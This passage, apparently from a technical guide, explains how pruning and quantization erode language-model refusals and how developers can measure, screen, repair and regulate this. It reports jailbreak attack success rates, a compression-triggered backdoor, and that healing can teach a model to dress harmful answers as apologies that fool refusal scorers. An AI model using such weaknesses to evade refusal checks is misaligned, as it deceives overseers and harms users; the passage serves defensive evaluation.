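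Suppose pruning lowers the share of valid records from 96% to 60%, and restoring layer 20 raises it to 87%. That recovers (87 − 60)/(96 − 60), or 75%, of the loss.

Restoration has the opposite weakness to ablation, because it can miss a layer that works only together with another damaged layer. The next table shows two simplified cases in which pruning has damaged layers 20 and 24. In one case either layer is enough to keep the format, and in the other the model needs both.

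| Version of the model | Valid records if either layer is enough | Valid records if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96% | 96% |
| Dense, with only layer 20 pruned | 96% | 60% |
| Dense, with only layer 24 pruned | 96% | 60% |
| Both layers pruned | 60% | 60% |
| Both pruned, then layer 20 restored | 96% | 60% |
| Both pruned, then layer 24 restored | 96% | 60% |

If either layer is enough to produce the format, damaging one has no visible effect, but restoring one after both are damaged brings the format back. If the model needs both layers, damaging one breaks the format, and restoring only one doesn't help. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves corresponding results for experiments that swap internal signals instead of weights. It also covers parts whose contributions add up, which both kinds of experiment find. Running both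 kinds therefore distinguishes the three cases. In the paper's experiments, the parts that could replace each other were typically backup paths for the same function.

Real results will be less clear. Restoring a layer's weights partly undoes the pruning, so it may improve every ability a little. The tester should also measure an unrelated ability, to see whether the layer matters for JSON in particular. With 32 layers to compare, restoring some of them will raise the score by a few points by chance, so the tester should retest the best one on new emails.

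SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights, so the tester has to copy in the whole layer from the dense model, not just the deleted weights. If the model was healed (trained further after pruning), its other layers have adapted to the pruned layer, and the original may no longer work with them. Failing to recover the behaviour by restoring that layer would then be weak evidence that the layer was undamaged.

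Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, restored much smaller pieces to recover refusals. They used Wanda to remove half the weights from six models that accept images and text, which raised the attack success rate by 3 to 15 percentage points. They then ranked the attention heads by how much each affected responses to harmful requests, and put back a few pruned weights in the most important heads.

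In Qwen2.5-VL, restoring about two in every million pruned weights lowered the attack success rate from 14.5% to 11.0%. The unpruned model's rate was 1.9%, so this reversed only 27% of the increase caused by pruning. The average score on two tests of ordinary image questions stayed at 88.6, which suggests that the restored weights mattered specifically for safety.

Restoration was less specific to safety in Qwen2-VL pruned in the two-in-four pattern. It recovered 21% of the lost safety and 19% of the lost performance on ordinary questions, so the restored weights may have repaired the model in general. Across the six models at 50% sparsity, the recovered share of safety ranged from 15% to 104%. The 104% comes from a model that had lost only 2.9 points, so a small change in attack success changes the share a lot.

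A restoration test takes more work than a behavioural test because it repeats the behavioural test after each restoration. Checking 500 emails after restoring each of 32 layers takes 16,000 answers. A restoration test is worth running only once a direct test has found a loss that the developer wants to repair.

### The direction linked to refusal

Measuring internal signals takes less work than restoring every layer. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in these signals, each of which is a vector of thousands of numbers. Chhabra and Khalili estimated this direction from the difference between a model's average signals on harmful and harmless requests. They chose the layer and token position where the direction was most closely tied to refusal, which they call the direction's source.

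One direction still controlled refusal in all nine compressed models they examined. To compare it with the dense model's direction, they used cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v/(‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table shows the rise in attack success for requests with adversarial suffixes.

| Version | Source moved | Cosine with the dense model's direction | Rise in attack success |
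|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wanda, safety text | Yes | 0.35 | 4 points |
| Llama 2, Wanda, general text | Yes | 0.54 | 15 points |
| Llama 2, magnitude pruning | Yes | 0.34 | 26 points |
| Llama 3, Wanda, safety text | Yes | 0.73 | 3 points |
| Llama 3, Wanda, general text | No | 0.90 | 12 points |
| Four quantized versions | No | 0.99 or higher | Not published |

Chhabra and Khalili attribute the greater harm from pruning to these shifts, but the first five rows don't support using the cosine to measure that harm. Two Llama 2 versions have almost the same cosine, 0.35 and 0.34, but attack success rose by 4 points in one and 26 in the other. In both Llama models, calibrating Wanda on safety text instead of general text changed the direction more but preserved more refusals.

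The low cosines may also exaggerate the change. When the source moves, the two directions being compared come from different layers or token positions, and these could differ even within the dense model. If two candidates were almost equally good, a small disturbance could change which one the procedure selected. The only pruned version whose source stayed in place also has the highest cosine, 0.90. Comparing the directions at the same layer and position in both models would remove this problem.

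The measurement did help with repair. Chhabra and Khalili strengthened the dense model's refusal direction in one layer of each pruned model. For Llama 2 pruned with general text, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 24% to about 14%, still above the dense model's 9%. Average ability hardly changed.

Kadadekar found the opposite mismatch in quantized models. He measured the refusal direction in 11 versions compressed with AWQ or GPTQ. In seven of them, the refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points with little loss of text quality. The cosine similarity between the compressed and original directions was above 0.97 in every version, including one whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points. A tester who accepted any model with a cosine above 0.95 would have approved all seven versions that had lost refusals.

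One possible reason is that a cosine ignores length. If compression reduced the refusal signal to a third of its strength without changing its direction, the cosine would still be 1. Kadadekar proposes measuring the signal's strength in future work. The later parts of the network that convert the signal into words could also have changed.

Three other internal measurements did no better at identifying the dangerous versions. The change in the model's uncertainty about its first token did not separate them from the rest, and neither did the change in how well its confidence matched its accuracy. Kadadekar also measured quantization error in the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests. The error was 1.39 times as large as in other neurons, but this was true of safe and dangerous versions alike. With so few models, the study could have missed a weak relationship,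 but a screen that decides which models to approve would need a strong one.

### Changes in the wording of refusals

Kadadekar had more success with the answers themselves. When a model lost refusals, its answers to harmful requests tended to open in more varied ways. He combined four changes from the original model into an index:

- the share of answers with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of answers
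- how evenly the answers were spread across those openings
- the average length of refusals

He scaled each change to between 0 and 1, weighted it by its correlation with lost refusals, and added the results to get an index. He classed the 23 of 45 compressed versions with an index below 0.10 as low risk. The other 22 included all ten dangerous versions, counting a borderline case whose text quality had fallen slightly more than the definition allowed.

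The perfect score is limited evidence because Kadadekar chose the weights and cutoff using the same 45 versions on which he tested the index. Even on new models of the same kind, detecting ten out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The index still detected all ten when he recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out one version each time. But other versions of the same model remained in the data, and he kept the same four features and cutoff. A better check would leave out whole model families.

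A much simpler rule, which needs only the name of the format, does almost as well on these data. A tester would directly test every AWQ and GPTQ version, and every GGUF version at about 3 bits or fewer. That is 23 versions, one more than the index selects, and they also include all ten dangerous cases. Both the rule and the index were judged on the data they came from, which is a weakness, but the comparison suggests that the index adds little here.

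The index also saves less work than a screen should, because it needs answers to harmful requests from both models, and anyone who has those answers can score them for refusals directly. It may be most useful as a second check on the scorer. If the wording of answers changes sharply while the refusal rate stays the same, a person should read some of them, because the scorer may be missing partial compliance or a new kind of refusal. Kadadekar warns that the index needs recalibration for other systems, and he didn't test it on pruned models.

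### Invented steps and a screen based on weights

Kennedy and Kennedy looked for a different failure, in which a model adds steps to a procedure it should only repeat. They wrote 24 artificial operating procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that applied only under a certain condition. The model received the right procedure along with a distracting one and had to list the exact steps. The researchers counted the steps in its answer that belonged to other procedures.

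They compared magnitude pruning with low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Low-rank compression keeps the strongest patterns in the matrix and discards the weaker ones, without deleting individual weights. The table shows the change in invented steps per query relative to the original model.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps per query (95% interval) |
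|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Low-rank, mild | 1.07 | 1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral 7B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.20 | 2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| Mistral 7B | Magnitude pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low-rank, mild | 1.09 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.29 | 1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Magnitude pruning | 1.29 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |
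| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Qwen3-8B | Magnitude pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

This result favours pruning. At similar perplexity, the pruned models invented almost no extra steps, while the low-rank ones invented many more. The contrast is especially clear for Mistral, where pruning raised perplexity more than mild low-rank compression did but didn't cause the same fault. Models with similar perplexity again behaved very differently, but here perplexity would have made pruning look worse than it was.

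There is less evidence that such a model can pass the usual perplexity limit of 1.15, because only the mild Mistral version both met the limit and clearly invented steps. Kennedy and Kennedy also mark the Qwen versions as acceptable, although a ratio of 1.17 exceeds their stated limit. The limit would have ruled out the harmful Llama version. None of the three pruned versions met the limit, so the experiment doesn't show how pruned models that pass it behave.

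Kennedy and Kennedy explain the contrast by the pattern of the error. Low-rank compression changes many weights in a coordinated way, while the errors from magnitude pruning are more scattered. They built a screen from two numbers that need no test prompts. Let W<sub>t</sub> be an original weight matrix, ΔW<sub>t</sub> the change that compression makes to it, and ‖·‖² the sum of squared entries:

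coherent fraction = Σ<sub>t</sub>(σ<sub>t,1</sub>² + … + σ<sub>t,8</sub>²)/Σ<sub>t</sub>‖ΔW<sub>t</sub>‖²

error rate = Σ<sub>t</sub>‖ΔW<sub>t</sub>‖²/Σ<sub>t</sub>‖W<sub>t</sub>‖²

The values σ<sub>t,1</sub> to σ<sub>t,8</sub> are the eight largest singular values of ΔW<sub>t</sub>, which measure the strength of the main patterns in the error. The screen flags a model if its coherent fraction is above 0.007 and its error rate is above 0.01. Pruned Mistral had an error rate of 0.032, twice that of the mild low-rank version, but passed because its coherent fraction was 0.0054. The mild low-rank version of Llama had a coherent fraction of 0.0090 but passed because its error rate was 0.0065.

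The screen classified all six Mistral and Llama versions correctly, but Kennedy and Kennedy had fitted the thresholds to those six. They also computed the two numbers at other compression levels without testing whether those models invented steps. With half its weights removed, Llama was just above the limit for the coherent fraction. Many of the refusal studies used this sparsity, so testing whether Llama invents steps at that level would be a useful check of the screen.

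Even a well-tested version of this screen would not cover refusals, because its two numbers measure the size and pattern of the error, not what the changed weights do. A small, scattered change like the one Wei and colleagues used to remove refusals could pass both thresholds. The invented-steps test is more widely useful because it measures behaviour directly and developers can adapt it to the procedures a model will follow.

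### Screening many versions before testing them

A quick screen could help a developer who has many pruned versions and can test only a few thoroughly. The developer should use it to decide which versions to test first or discard, but not which to approve. Suppose five of 20 versions have lost refusals, and a screen catches each of the five with 90% probability. If its errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five passes. At a detection rate of 72%, the lower limit for Kadadekar's index, the chance is 81%.

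A false alarm is less serious than a missed failure, because the developer loses a usable version but doesn't release a harmful one. False alarms could still be systematic. A developer who judged Chhabra and Khalili's versions by their refusal directions would have discarded the ones that kept the most refusals.

Repairing the damage that these tools locate creates a new model, which needs its own test on fresh harmful and harmless requests.

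## Deciding whether to release a pruned model

A release decision depends on both the ability benchmarks and the refusal test, and their order affects how much work the testing takes and how fair the result is. The tester should set the pass marks before running any tests, then run the ones that take the least work early to rule out hopeless candidates.

### The order of the tests

Before running anything, the tester should write down the claim to be tested, including the harmful requests it covers, the scoring method, the tolerated loss, the confidence level and the number of prompts. The same document should limit the rise in over-refusals, list any groups of prompts that must pass on their own, and divide the prompts into separate sets. One set is for choosing among pruned versions, one is for the release test, and at least one is kept in reserve in case the chosen version fails and needs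 repair.

Developers should test the exact file they will release, running on the software that will serve it. They often quantize a model after pruning it, and a test of the pruned 16-bit version doesn't cover the 4-bit file that users download. The software matters because rounding errors alone changed some scores when Kübler and colleagues reran an uncompressed model. Recording the weight file's checksum, the software version, the chat template, the system prompt and the decoding settings lets anyone confirm later that the tested and released models match.

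The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter similarly says that a risk assessment should include, as far as developers can foresee, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, because both can change how well safeguards work.

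Tests of the dense model can't replace tests of the pruned one, because *Fewer Weights, More Problems* shows that someone can prepare a model so that it behaves harmfully only after pruning.

Next, a developer can run ability benchmarks such as perplexity and MMLU on every version and discard the broken ones, since these benchmarks take little computing time and need no human scorers. A test of a more fragile skill, such as function calling, would catch some damage that exam questions miss.

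Every remaining version should then go through the refusal and over-refusal tests, even if it looks undamaged, because Kadadekar's nine hidden dangers looked undamaged too. If several versions do well, the developer picks one using the selection prompts and runs the release test only on that version.

The results should include a separate line for each stratum, with the number of prompts, the refusals lost and gained, and the share of unintelligible answers. Samwald and colleagues also ask developers to give regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the case for release. These samples and conditions would also be useful to anyone buying a pruned model.

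### An invented release case

In this invented example, a company prunes a chat model and finds that its perplexity is 1.04 times the dense model's and its MMLU score is 0.4 points lower. Both results pass the usual checks. The company then gives 1,500 harmful prompts to both models and scores the answers without error.

| | Pruned model refuses | Pruned model doesn't refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
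| Dense model refuses | 1,375 | 50 | 1,425 |
| Dense model doesn't refuse | 23 | 52 | 75 |
| Total | 1,398 | 102 | 1,500 |

The pruned model lost 50 refusals and gained 23, so its refusal rate fell by 27/1,500, or 1.8 percentage points. The non-inferiority formula gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of −2.7 points for the change. The model therefore fails if the company set a margin of two points but passes if it set one of three.

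The measured loss of 1.8 points is within the two-point margin, so someone who compared only those two numbers would have approved the model. Requiring "no significant difference" would have meant rejecting it under either margin, because the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.1% one-sided, or 0.2% two-sided. The loss is almost certainly real and probably smaller than three points.

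If the true loss is 1.8 points, the company would need to test about 75,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing the two-point margin, because only 0.2 points remain to cover sampling error. Repairing the model is likely to be cheaper.

The total also hides where the losses are. Suppose the company had divided its prompts into four strata:

| Stratum | Prompts | Dense model refuses | Pruned model refuses | Lost / gained | Change | 95% lower limit |
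|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests in English | 600 | 594 | 591 | 6 / 3 | −0.5 points | −1.3 points |
| Plain requests in other languages | 300 | 285 | 281 | 10 / 6 | −1.3 points | −3.5 points |
| Jailbreak templates | 300 | 261 | 238 | 28 / 5 | −7.7 points | −10.7 points |
| Long conversations | 300 | 285 | 288 | 6 / 9 | +1.0 points | −1.1 points |

More than half of the lost refusals come from the jailbreak templates, although they make up a fifth of the prompts. The overall loss of 1.8 points depends on that share, which the company chose. If half of the harmful requests in real use used such templates and the rest kept the same proportions, the loss would be 4.0 points.

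The other languages fail a three-point margin because 300 prompts are too few to rule out a loss of more than three points, even though the measured loss is small. More prompts might well show whether these languages meet the margin, but for jailbreak templates they would only confirm the failure.

To test over-refusal, the company gives both models 500 harmless requests that look harmful. The dense model wrongly declines 40 and the pruned model 31. The pruned model declines 12 that the dense model answered and answers 21 that the dense model declined. The rate falls by 1.8 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the change is a rise of 0.1 points, so the pruned model passes any reasonable limit on over-refusal. This helps users with harmless questions, but it shouldn't count towards the harmful-request margin, because a model that had become more willing to answer everything would produce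 the same pattern.

The company may release the model if its document required only a three-point margin on the total, but not if it required every stratum to pass. Either way, when the company publishes the result, it should state that the result covers single attempts, the templates and languages in the test, and one combination of system prompt and serving software. The result does not cover new jailbreaks, repeated attempts or tool use, and it no longer applies once someone quantizes or fine-tunes the model further.

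### Who should set the margin

The conclusion about the hypothetical model depends on whether the margin is two points or three. Statistical analysis can't determine the margin, because choosing it means deciding how much additional harm is acceptable in return for a smaller or faster model.

Converting the margin into a count makes the decision more concrete. If the service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of two percentage points allows up to 200 more of them to go unrefused, and a margin of three allows up to 300. A company might accept that increase for insults but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. Separate margins for each type of harm are therefore better than one for the total, but testing them takes many more prompts.

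A margin in percentage points can also be too wide for a model that rarely fails. The dense model in the example fails to refuse 5% of the harmful prompts and the pruned one fails to refuse 6.8%, which is 36% more failures. If the dense model had failed on only 0.1% of prompts, a two-point margin would let the pruned model fail up to 21 times as often. A tester can prevent this by also limiting the ratio of the two failure rates, or the pruned model's own failure rate.

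The decision also depends on what the company gains from pruning. If 4-bit quantization would save as much memory and keep more refusals, even a one-point drop in refusals is hard to justify. A larger drop might be tolerable if the service has a separate filter for harmful answers and someone has tested that filter with the pruned model.

The team that wants to ship the model is badly placed to weigh all this, because it benefits from a generous margin and seldom bears the harm. Samwald and colleagues let the developer set the acceptance criteria, provided it describes and justifies them. But they also want at least one senior manager with no responsibility for research or product development to monitor the risks, with a lighter version for small companies. The same separation would suit a non-inferiority margin. The product team can propose a margin and explain the drawbacks of a stricter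 one, but someone outside the team should decide.

A company that deploys somebody else's pruned model has a strong case for setting its own margin. A bank, for example, knows how many fraudulent requests it receives and what they cost its customers, and the model's developer doesn't. But neither company bears most of the damage from the gravest harms, which is a good argument for letting a regulator set the margin for those harms.

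The code uses "safety margin" differently, to mean an allowance for uncertainty in the assessment and for safeguards that people may get round. A tester needs such an allowance too, because scorers make errors. If the company's scorer made errors as often as the judge in Zeng's study, measured differences would be about 80% of the true ones. The measured limit of 2.7 points would then correspond to a true loss of up to 3.4 points, and the invented model would fail the three-point margin as well.

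### Repairing a model that failed

A developer whose model fails can prune the dense model again more carefully or train the pruned one further. For methods such as Wanda, the simplest repair is to prune again with refusals in the calibration text, which sharply reduced the success of attacks in Chhabra and Khalili's experiments. These refusals should resemble the ones the model lost. In the invented case, they should be refusals of requests inside jailbreak templates, since refusals of plain English requests need little repair. The text should also include some harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers, so that pruning keeps the parts of the model that distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

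Another repair is to protect the parts of the network that respond to harmful requests. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, from November 2025, does this with a method that prunes the model afresh for each batch of prompts. It prunes channels, which are the individual inputs to a weight matrix. The researchers first recorded how strongly each channel responds to general text, to harmless prompts and to harmful ones. When a new batch arrives, the method runs a small sample of its signals a few layers ahead to estimate which channels the batch will use.

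Let p be the pattern of channel activity for the new batch, and let q<sub>safe</sub> and q<sub>harm</sub> be the stored patterns for harmless and harmful prompts. The protection switches on when the batch is clearly closer to the harmful pattern:

KL(p ‖ q<sub>safe</sub>) − KL(p ‖ q<sub>harm</sub>) ≥ τ

Here τ is a threshold. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its description, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

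Suppose a matrix has 1,000 channels and the pruning ratio is 30%, so 700 channels stay. Without protection, the method keeps the 700 with the highest ordinary importance scores. With protection, under the researchers' settings, it keeps the 300 channels that were most active on harmful prompts and chooses the other 400 by their ordinary scores.

The share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrongly accepted at a 30% pruning ratio fell from 0.353 to 0.216, according to the paper's text. The paper's table gives a smaller improvement, from 0.313 to 0.254. For Qwen2.5-14B, the table shows a fall from 0.169 to 0.092.

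Each comparison is with the same pruning method without protection. The researchers treated the unpruned model as the standard and gave it an error rate of zero, so even the better Llama figure leaves the protected model wrongly accepting more than a fifth of harmful requests. That is an improvement, but still far outside a margin of two or three points. The researchers kept the test prompts separate from the prompts behind the stored patterns, but both sets came from the same collection, so unfamiliar kinds of request might not switch the protection on.

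The test should also include the serving software, because this method combines the signals from all the prompts in a batch (20 in the experiments). A harmful request that shares a batch with 19 ordinary ones may not shift the combined signal enough to trigger the protection. A tester who sends only harmful prompts could therefore see more refusals than users will get, and should mix harmful and ordinary prompts in realistic proportions.

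*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pruning to align a finished model while keeping its performance.

The remaining option is healing with refusal examples, the only one of these options that can teach the model something new after pruning. The dense model can write the examples, which keeps the pruned model's refusals close to the original in their wording and in which requests they cover. The number of examples needs care, because the healing that restored the most refusals for Dhoka and colleagues also brought back wrong refusals of harmless questions. A developer should therefore include harmless examples too, and measure the rates of correct and wrong refusals again afterwards.

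### Why a repaired model needs fresh prompts

Suppose the company in the invented case heals its model on the 50 prompts whose refusals it lost, and the only effect is that the model refuses those 50 again. It would then refuse 1,448 of the 1,500 prompts on the old test, more than the dense model's 1,425. On new prompts from the same source, it would still refuse about 1.8 percentage points less often than the dense model. The company could therefore no longer use the old test to tell a repaired model from one that had only memorised those 50 prompts.

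The problem arises even if no test prompt enters the training data. A developer who tries ten calibration texts and keeps the one that gives the best score on the old prompts has indirectly fitted the model to those prompts. Some of the apparent improvement will be luck and will disappear on a new set of prompts.

Fresh test prompts also have to differ enough from the repair data. If the repair data contain a request for a fake bank message and the new test contains the same request with another bank's name, the model may refuse only because the wording is familiar. When the company first divides its prompts, it should put near-copies in the same set. For jailbreaks, it should hold back whole templates, because a new request in a familiar template doesn't test whether the model still refuses when an attacker changes the template.

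The company also has to rerun the ability and over-refusal tests on the repaired model, and should still compare it with the original dense model. If the company compared each new version with the previous one instead, three successive versions could each lose 1.5 points and pass a two-point margin, but the third would refuse 4.5 points less often than the original.

Even with fresh prompts, each repaired version gets another chance to pass by luck, so the company should decide in advance how many attempts to allow and apply the Bonferroni correction. With five attempts, each test would use a 1% error rate, which requires about 62% more prompts per test to keep the same chance of approving a good model.

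Samwald and colleagues likewise require another risk assessment after a model fails and the developer adds safeguards, but they set no limit on the number of rounds. They do list keeping training and test data separate as one sign of a valid evaluation. They also ask developers to describe the limits of their safeguards, for example that training on bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot. This warning applies to healing, which may teach a model to open harmful answers with an apology, so that a phrase matcher scores them as refusals.

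### What EU rules ask of compressed versions

The commitments in the safety chapter of the EU code can cover a pruned version of a model, although the chapter doesn't mention pruning or quantization. According to its glossary, a model can have many versions, including ones with different safeguards, and the commitments apply to whichever versions are relevant.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and list quantization as an example. Pruning isn't listed, but it fits the description, so a developer that prunes its own model keeps all the duties that came with the original. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

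For most of the models in the refusal studies, those duties don't include the code's safety commitments, which concern models with "systemic risk". EU law presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters would pass that threshold only after training on about 208 trillion tokens. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

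Those providers must update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined the case for release. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish a full reassessment before the changed model reaches the market. Losing refusals would be a good reason to reassess, but a provider that checks only perplexity and MMLU may never discover the loss. The code also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points that the provider defines, and a careful provider could include every compression.

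The code lets a provider skip some duties, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, because a model that knows less chemistry is less useful to someone trying to make a poison. But a pruned model will usually meet the condition because pruning damaged its abilities, so meeting it doesn't show that the model's refusals survived.

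Other conditions could also exclude such a model. The provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, know of no difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and allow for uncertainty in its measurements. Compression has often weakened refusals in experiments, so a provider that hasn't tested refusals would struggle to argue that it had no reason for concern. Still, the code would be clearer if it required a direct comparison of refusals before a compressed version could use the exemption.

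The rules are much looser for someone who prunes another company's model. Under the guidelines, that person takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

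Pruning alone uses far less than a third of the original training compute, since it may need only a few hundred samples of calibration text. Healing would rarely reach a third either. Suppose someone prunes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens to 5 billion parameters, then heals it on 200 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the healing uses about 1% of the original compute. To exceed a third, it would need almost 7 trillion tokens.

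Compute is a poor measure of this risk, because pruning that removes half of a model's refusals takes no more compute than pruning that leaves them intact. Under the guidelines, the threshold is indicative and each case is judged individually, so the Commission could in principle treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. Until it does, a company that downloads a third party's pruned model can't assume that anyone had a legal duty to test the model's refusals.
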